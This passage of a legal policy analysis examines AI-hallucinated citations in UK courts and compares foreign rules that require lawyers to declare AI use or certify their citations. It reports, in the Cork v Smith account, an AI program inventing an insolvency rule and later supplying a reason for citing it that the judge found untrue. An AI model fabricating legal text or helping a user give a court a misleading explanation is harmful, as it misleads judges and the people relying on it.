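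An AI declaration would have worked only if an administrator had known that a research button in familiar software worked like a chatbot. According to the judge, the firm had not understood this either. The case therefore supports the Council's point about integrated tools. It also suggests that a certificate of checking could fail, because the administrator had already signed one formal statement in the solicitor's name and would probably have signed another.

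LEAP also featured in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), a small claims appeal in the County Court at Dudley about the return of goods. The appellant's solicitors filed grounds of appeal, a skeleton argument and a list of authorities. Most of the cases were real, but some had the wrong reference numbers or were irrelevant, and the solicitors cited one for two propositions that it did not support. Opposing counsel noticed these errors. The documents also contained remarks that were not addressed to the court, such as "your client was a litigant in person".

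The skeleton argument ended with the name of the firm's director. She told Judge Grimshaw that she had not drafted, supervised or reviewed it, and that the firm's software had added her name automatically. A consultant solicitor took full responsibility and said that a paralegal had used LEAP's research tools for what he called internal working notes. The judge accepted that he was remorseful, but found the director's explanation hard to accept because her name was at the end of the document, where an author would sign. Solicitor News's *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* (2026) reports that the judge referred both solicitors and the firm to the SRA.

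This skeleton argument appeared to meet the Council's February condition, since it bore a solicitor's name. If her account is right, the named solicitor had never read it. The same template could easily have supplied a declaration of AI use. The judge thought the simplest of checks would have exposed the errors. A confirmation like the Upper Tribunal's would have required that check, at least from a lawyer who took it seriously.

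### An invented rule from a large law firm

The most revealing case is the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), because the judge could read the lawyer's whole conversation with the AI system. Pinsent Masons, a large commercial firm, had made an unopposed application to transfer insolvency cases from one practitioner to another. In March 2026 Judge Mullen asked what power he had to release the outgoing liquidator from liability. The firm replied that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules gave him an express power, and set out the text in italics.

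The judge was surprised never to have noticed such a rule. He looked it up on the government's legislation website and found that the real rule 12.37(5) was about something else. When he asked the firm to explain, it wrote that the words summarised several provisions and it had not intended them as a quotation. He found this impossible to accept, and ordered the lawyers to say in witness statements whether they had used AI.

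A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, had put the judge's question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program invented the rule and, when Lawyer A asked for the exact wording, invented that too. Its replies included several warnings that it could not verify the text and that Lawyer A should check it on the legislation website before writing to the court. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks, kept the italics and the words "provides as follows", and sent the letter nine minutes after the last warning.

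The second letter came about in much the same way. Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the program, which replied that the quoted wording did not exist and that the honest response was to say so. Lawyer A rejected a draft apology, then asked the program to include a reason for having cited the rule. The program supplied a reason, which the judge found on the evidence before him to be untrue.

Two senior lawyers had approved the first letter. The partner took the quotation at face value, and the senior associate gave the letter only a cursory look because the partner had seen it. Neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI for the letter, and the associate said she had not heard of hallucinations at the time. Pinsent Masons reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay the extra costs. The judge publicly criticised the firm and the two senior lawyers. He considered contempt proceedings against Lawyer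 A but decided they would be disproportionate and that the regulator was better placed to investigate.

A declaration limited to statements of case and skeleton arguments would not have applied to either letter. If it had covered letters to the court, somebody would have had to ask Lawyer A about AI. The judge thought the first letter would probably not have gone out in that form if Lawyer A had told the supervisors about the AI and why the quotation marks had been removed. The associate might have made little of the mere use of AI, but it would have mattered a good deal for the second letter. She believed she was explaining a colleague's research, and a truthful answer about AI would have shown her that the colleague had done none. The judge suspected a hallucination without a declaration.

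It is harder to say whether a certificate would have worked. Lawyer A ignored both the program's repeated advice to check and the firm's policy of checking, so having to sign a certificate might have made no difference. It would probably have had more effect on the senior lawyers, who had each assumed that someone else had read the rule. If one of them had been required to confirm personally that the rule existed, the firm would have been much less likely to send the letter.

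### How many cases there are

The fullest count is by Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a public list. When he wrote about his first case in February 2025, he knew of two or three in the UK. His count had reached 76 by early September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 on 28 October, the day before the Council published its final report (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A week later the list had 101 entries, according to the Guardian, as relayed by the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес (*Прецедент, якого не існує*, 2026).

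Lee provisionally attributes 64 of the 100 entries to litigants in person, including companies without a lawyer and lawyers representing themselves. Another 18 involve lawyers or their firms, and the remaining 18 are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24 entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21, the High Court for 17, the Upper Tribunal for 16, the County Court for five and the Court of Appeal for one. Of these, the Civil Procedure Rules apply only in the High Court, the County Court and the Court of Appeal, so the practice direction that the Council wants would have covered at most 23 of the 100 entries.

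The Bureau of Investigative Journalism made a narrower count for the Guardian, covering published judgments in England and Wales in 2026. Bot Mutiny reported on 26 November that the Bureau had found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, not all of which involved invented citations. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. In another, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had made up. Bot Mutiny reported that people representing themselves were often involved, but gave no breakdown.

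Neither figure measures how often lawyers file false citations. Lee's list covers Scotland and includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as proven ones, and he warns that it can't be used to compare error rates. Litigants in person may dominate the list because so many people appear in employment and tax tribunals without a lawyer. Judges also have more reason to check their filings. If judges trust lawyers' citations, as the Council thinks they can, they will miss more of the lawyers' mistakes.

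On the day the Council published its final report, the High Court gave judgment in a challenge to the Crown Prosecution Service's decision to prosecute a boy over something he allegedly did at 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) explains that a senior prosecutor cited a non-existent case three times in her record of the decision. The boy's lawyers discovered this only because the service disclosed the record two weeks before the hearing. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. A rule about court documents would not have applied, because she wrote the record to explain a decision to prosecute.

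### Whether the existing duties deter

The rising count does not prove that professional duties fail to deter lawyers, because lawyers' use of AI has been rising too. If three times as many lawyers used AI for research as before, and the warnings halved the proportion who failed to check its output, the number of incidents would still rise by 50%. Nobody has published the figures needed to distinguish this from a real failure of deterrence.

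The dates of judgments can also mislead. Rahman and Mohammed both drafted their grounds in March 2025, before the High Court gave its warning in *Ayinde*, although the rulings in their cases came after it. The other lawyers' documents are a fairer test of the warning's effect because they were filed after it. Rasheed's firm filed its claim less than three weeks after the warning, and Newton's firm filed about five weeks after it. The solicitors in the Dudley case filed in October 2025 and Pinsent Masons in March 2026.

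These lawyers' accounts of what they knew are more informative than the totals. Newton had not heard of *Ayinde* four months after the High Court decided it, even though Judge Charman expected every litigation lawyer to know it. Rasheed did not realise that a Google search could produce AI text. The associate at Pinsent Masons had never heard of hallucinations, although the firm's own policy described them. The threat of referral to the SRA can do little to deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. For them, training or a question on a form when they file is likely to achieve more than a heavier penalty.

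## Courts abroad that require lawyers to declare or certify

Some courts abroad already require lawyers to answer a question about AI when they file a document. The Civil Justice Council described a few of these rules in its interim report, with examples from Texas, Pennsylvania, New South Wales and Singapore, but did not follow them. It mentioned Canada only in a list of places that have issued guidance.

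The rules require lawyers to do one or more of three things: disclose that they used AI, name the product, or certify that someone has checked the citations. Disclosing AI use is independent of checking citations. For example, a lawyer can truthfully disclose that ChatGPT wrote a page without having looked up any of the cases on it.

### Disclosure at the top of the document

The simplest rule the Council quoted comes from *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, a federal trial court. A party who uses generative AI to prepare a brief (a written legal argument, much like a skeleton argument) must disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. The judge can order the party to identify the passages prepared with AI, but the party need not name the tool or confirm that anyone has checked the citations.

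The Texas disclosure rule does not cover pleadings. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports a ruling that a man without a lawyer could not have broken the rule by using AI to write his complaint, the American counterpart of Particulars of Claim.

The Council left out the last part of the rule, under which a party who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that AI played no part in preparing it. The court therefore receives either a disclosure or a certification with every brief, but a lawyer who has never heard of the rule certifies falsely whenever he files an AI-assisted brief. Tahir Mohammed would have done so in good faith, because he apparently took an invented case from a Google search without realising that AI had written the answer.

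The rule took effect in September 2024 and sets no penalty of its own. It appears to be unchanged, since the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-103*, which took effect in September 2026, amends a different rule.

Canada's Federal Court, which hears many immigration cases, also requires disclosure at the start, with a declaration in the first paragraph of any document prepared for litigation that contains content created or generated by AI (*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings*, 2024). The declaration can cover the whole document or identify particular paragraphs. Lawyers, parties without lawyers and interveners must make it. The court urges them to verify AI-generated content but does not ask them to certify that they have, or to name the tool.

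The Council asked which uses of AI a declaration should cover. Under the Canadian notice, lawyers must declare AI use when the role of AI "resembles that of a co-author". A lawyer need not declare anything if AI only suggested changes or criticised her draft and she decided what to alter. A barrister who asks a chatbot for objections to her argument and answers one in her own words would probably have nothing to declare.

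Research is harder to classify. If a chatbot supplies one citation and the lawyer writes the rest, AI has directly provided some of the content, but few people would call it a co-author. This leaves some doubt about whether the notice covers research, the use of AI most likely to put an invented case before a judge.

The Federal Court also considered the argument that lawyers' duties make a declaration unnecessary. It accepted that lawyers have those duties, but thought it unfair to place extra responsibilities only on people who represent themselves. The Council did not face this problem because those people were outside its remit. If the guidance it now wants for them includes a declaration, the Council will have to explain why a lawyer who used the same chatbot does not have to make one.

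The notice states that a declaration will not by itself lead the court to draw an adverse inference. According to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, practice guidelines of June 2025 added a warning that a party or lawyer who fails to comply with the declaration requirement may have to pay costs or explain themselves to the court. The Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still refers parties to the 2024 notice.

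### Disclosure, the tool and a certificate together

In the Council's Pennsylvanian example, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania requires lawyers and self-represented parties to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing court papers. They must identify the exact passages, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record. Martinson (2025), in *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, reports that anyone who fails to comply risks a fine, referral to the state bar or another sanction.

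Other judges in the same court have chosen different combinations of requirements. Judge Baylson's *Standing Order Re* (2023) requires disclosure if a party used AI "in any way" to prepare a document, and a certificate that every citation is accurate, but does not require the tool's name. Judge Kai Scott's *Standing Order Re* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania) applies only when a party used generative AI in citing legal authority. The party must then disclose the use, name the program and certify the citations.

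A lawyer who finds her own cases but asks a chatbot to improve her prose would therefore have to tell Baylson and Arteaga, but not Scott. Baylson's wording does not limit the duty to generative AI, so read literally it covers a spellchecker that uses machine learning. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) finds the same confusion between AI and generative AI in many American orders. The Council's worry about defining AI use was reasonable, though Scott's order shows that a judge can limit the duty to citations.

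Browning (2025) notes that many American judges' standing orders require both disclosure and a certificate. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025) combines the two in one short statement, in which the lawyer names the tool and certifies, under penalty of perjury, that they have independently reviewed the document for accuracy and good law.

All these certificates add to the one American lawyers already give under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a court paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidentiary support and its legal arguments have a proper basis. English lawyers give no equivalent certificate with a skeleton argument, so a certificate that checks were made would add more in England than it does in Pennsylvania.

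### Certifying the citations

The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires something closer to a certificate of checking. According to the Council's summary of Practice Note SC Gen 23, an author who uses AI to prepare written submissions must verify in them that all citations and references exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. The summary mentions no duty to name the tool in submissions and no specific penalty for a breach.

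The practice note is stricter about evidence. An affidavit or witness statement must include a declaration that AI did not generate its content, similar to the one the Council later recommended for witnesses of fact. A party must ask for permission to use AI to prepare an exhibit, and the court may give it in exceptional cases.

When the Council considered pleadings and skeleton arguments, it read the New South Wales rule as apparently requiring lawyers to state whether they had used AI. The rule does so only indirectly. An author has to verify the citations only after using AI, so a judge who sees the verification can infer that the author used it, but the statement itself concerns only the citations.

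Judge Brantley Starr in Texas has lawyers certify that either AI will not draft any part of any filing in the case or a human being will check whatever it drafts against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. His wording appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*. Because every lawyer signs the same sentence, the judge gets an assurance about checking without learning whether a lawyer uses AI.

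This avoids much of the Council's concern about disputes over prompts, because an opponent learns nothing about the lawyer's methods. But the lawyer signs at the start of the case, and someone who promises in January to check AI-drafted text may have forgotten by June, when the brief is due. The Upper Tribunal's confirmation in English immigration cases covers the authorities in the documents the lawyer is filing, so it comes when a reminder is most useful.

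Singapore's courts do not require a statement about AI use when a party files a document. According to the Council, their guidance permits AI and emphasises accuracy, and a court user who used AI may later have to declare that they complied with the guidance. This is close to the English position under the judicial guidance of October 2025. The Council did not describe a specific sanction for a false declaration in Singapore.

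| Rule | What triggers it | Must disclose AI use? | Must name the tool? | Must certify the citations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | Using generative AI to prepare a brief | Yes | No | No |
| Federal Court of Canada | Including AI-generated content | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Arteaga | Using generative AI to prepare any court paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Baylson | Using AI in any way to prepare a court paper | Yes | No | Yes |
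| Judge Scott | Using generative AI in citing authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Starr | Appearing in a case | No | No | Promises to check anything AI drafts |
| New South Wales, written submissions | Using AI to prepare them | By implication | None mentioned | Yes |
| Singapore | A request from the court | Only if asked | None mentioned | Only if asked, as part of following the guidance |

### How many lawyers make the declaration

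The best evidence on compliance, from Canada, is discouraging. The Federal Court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, and "only three or four" declared AI use, according to its then chief justice, Paul Crampton, on the podcast described in CBA National's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. If AI had written part of 1% of those filings, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

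Crampton suggested that lawyers either were not using AI to draft their submissions, did not know about the requirement, or were deliberately ignoring it. The first explanation looks unlikely given his later remark, quoted by Schmitz (2025) in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, that when speakers at conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. Some of those lawyers may use it only for emails or suggestions, which they need not declare, and conference attendees may be unusually keen on AI. Even so, three or four declarations in a year are hard to explain without widespread non-compliance.

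It is unclear how much of this non-disclosure was due to ignorance. Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* reports that the court's judges posted videos about the requirement, so the court evidently thought better publicity would help. Fear of a judge's disapproval may also deter lawyers from declaring AI use, but Crampton still found the number of declarations "disconcerting" in October 2025, even after the court had promised in May 2024 not to draw adverse inferences.

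The low count defeats the purpose Crampton gave for the rule, which was to have the other side look more carefully at citations and evidence in documents that AI had helped to write. When almost nobody declares, opponents are rarely prompted to take that extra care, and they may wrongly take the absence of a declaration as reassurance.

The 2024 figure does not show what would happen under an enforced rule. The court added its express warning about costs only in June 2025, the same month it first made a lawyer personally pay costs for breaking the requirement. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the period since, or for Texas, Pennsylvania or New South Wales.

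### False citations where courts require a declaration

Invented cases have continued to appear in Federal Court filings since the court introduced the requirement. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court* describes *Hussein*, a 2025 immigration case in which the court could not find some of the authorities a lawyer had cited and repeatedly directed him to supply them. He revealed only after the last direction that he had relied on Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration lawyers. He had not independently verified its citations.

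In what appears to be the same case, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally. Crampton called the order a signal and said that larger awards, or even contempt proceedings, could follow. Singh (2026), in *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*, reports that the court went further in March 2026 and ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs, a higher measure that comes closer to the other side's full legal bill.

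The Texas rule failed in a similar way in *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Joy Wilson's lawyer wanted to show that her former job resembled a new one, so he asked ChatGPT to compare the two job descriptions. ChatGPT's answer included 11 fabricated statements, which he presented as direct quotations in Wilson's sworn declaration and relied on in a brief. He did not disclose that he had used AI. The defendant's lawyers discovered the fabrication when they looked for the quotations in the job description.

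Judge Ed Kinkeade held that, by staying silent, the lawyer had falsely certified that he had not used AI. The judge didn't need to decide whether the lawyer had meant to hide his use of AI. This is an advantage of the Texas rule, given how much effort the English courts spent on Sarah Forey's explanations. But the false certificate made little difference to the outcome, because the judge based the sanctions on the separate breach of Rule 11. He ordered the lawyer to pay the defendant's costs of preparing its reply and to take two hours of training on AI.

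A lawyer who had read the first-page requirement while drafting that brief might have disclosed the use of ChatGPT. The defendant would then have known to check the quotations, though it checked them anyway. A certificate confined to legal citations would not have covered the error, because ChatGPT invented evidence.

*Allbaugh v University of Scranton*, another federal case from Pennsylvania, is poor evidence that requiring a certificate fails to make people check their authorities. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks American court orders on AI, reports that a former lawyer who represented himself cited a case that did not exist. Judge Karoline Mehalchick fined him $1,000 and held that her standing order applied to him. That order requires anyone who uses generative AI to name the tool, identify the passages and certify that the authorities are accurate. But he had filed the document before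 the case came to her, so he had little reason to know about her order.

Martinson found in July 2025 that American lawyers were still citing invented cases in court filings although dozens of federal judges had issued orders about AI. The orders have therefore not solved the problem, but many of them only remind lawyers of their duties, and lawyers also file in courts that have no such order. Testing whether certificates work would require comparing the rate of false citations before judges who require them and judges who don't, allowing for the kinds of case each judge hears. No such comparison seems to exist.

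Reported cases also cannot show how often declarations or certificates prevent mistakes, only that they sometimes fail. If a lawyer reads a certificate, checks her authorities and deletes an invented one, no judge hears of it, whereas if she signs without checking, the false citation may end up in a judgment.

Some American judges now order declarations from people who have already caused a problem. Ropes & Gray describe two decisions from December 2025 involving people without lawyers. In one, Judge Marilyn Horan struck out a reply containing an invented quotation and ordered its author to attach a certificate to every later filing, disclosing any AI tools used and confirming the citations. In the other, Judge Julia Munley imposed a similar duty on a man recently released from prison, but decided not to punish him. Such an order applies only to the person who receives it, who will almost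 certainly know about it, but it comes too late to prevent the first false citation.

### Whether courts have withdrawn or rejected such rules

EDRM's *Judicial Orders* lists a rule proposed by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The rule would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a person had checked the result. In June 2024 the court announced that it would not adopt a special rule for the time being. The same month, the Northern District of Texas, whose decisions are appealed to the Fifth Circuit, announced its own disclosure rule.

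None of the courts described here appears to have withdrawn a declaration rule, and several have tightened theirs. The Federal Court of Canada added a warning about penalties. According to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, another Texas court decided to revise its rule because more people were filing AI-generated material without checking it. Judge Scott issued her standing order in March 2025, within a week of fining a lawyer $2,500 for citing invented cases. Judges who encounter the problem tend to add a requirement, but this does not show that the requirements work.

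National rules have proved harder to agree on. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes an American federal project on AI that officials were close to shelving, partly because of the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. The project covers more than declarations in briefs, so its difficulties are not a rejection of declarations, but they suggest that the Council was right to expect trouble with definitions.

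### The decision not to review foreign practice in full

The Council described its research on foreign courts as a "very brief look". It found that some courts require declarations at the outset and others do not, and thought it unclear whether any consensus had emerged, even among common law courts. It therefore decided that a full review would not be the best use of its working group's limited resources. Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer do not mention foreign rules in their accounts of the final report.

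The Council was right about the lack of consensus. Judges in one Pennsylvania court disagree about what lawyers must disclose, and most of the court's judges may require nothing. The American law firm Troutman Pepper Locke found that only three of the court's 31 district and senior judges had addressed generative AI, although Ropes & Gray's tracker lists a few more. Canadian courts also differ. Canadian Lawyer reports that British Columbia's Court of Appeal relies on its ordinary remedies for misconduct, including costs orders, when someone files inaccurate AI-generated material.

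A lack of consensus is a weak reason for not looking further. The differences between courts' rules gave the Council a chance to compare how well they worked, and it accepted that jurisdictions could learn from one another "on points of detail". Whether lawyers must disclose AI use, name the tool or certify citations is such a detail.

The working group could have used existing research for a wider survey. At about the end of 2025, Ropes & Gray's public tracker had 190 entries under disclosure or verification, 479 that suggested caution and five that prohibited AI. These figures are not totals of courts, because they include individual rulings as well as standing rules, and one entry can fall into several categories. The working group could still have used the tracker to find the relevant orders. In January 2026, a month before the interim report, New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial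 Intelligence and the Courts (2026) published a model rule and the results of a nationwide study of rules on AI in court papers.

The Council's brief look also led it to refer to "US state court" requirements for skeleton arguments, although both the American rules it quoted come from federal courts. More importantly, it left out the part of the Texas rule that treats a brief with no AI disclosure as a certificate that generative AI was not used.

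A fuller review would probably have strengthened the Council's case against a simple declaration of AI use. The legal press had reported Crampton's complaint that hardly anyone was declaring by October 2025, four months before the interim report. The complaint is better evidence than anything the Council cited for its view, because it shows many lawyers failing to comply with a real disclosure rule.

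The Council's failure to consult on a certificate of checking is harder to excuse, because it already knew about such certificates. The interim report described those in New South Wales and in Arteaga's order. Surveying more courts would have produced more examples but, on present evidence, no proof that certificates reduce false citations. The working group could have learned more by asking the New South Wales court how often lawyers include the required verification, and how many submissions that contain it still cite nonexistent cases.
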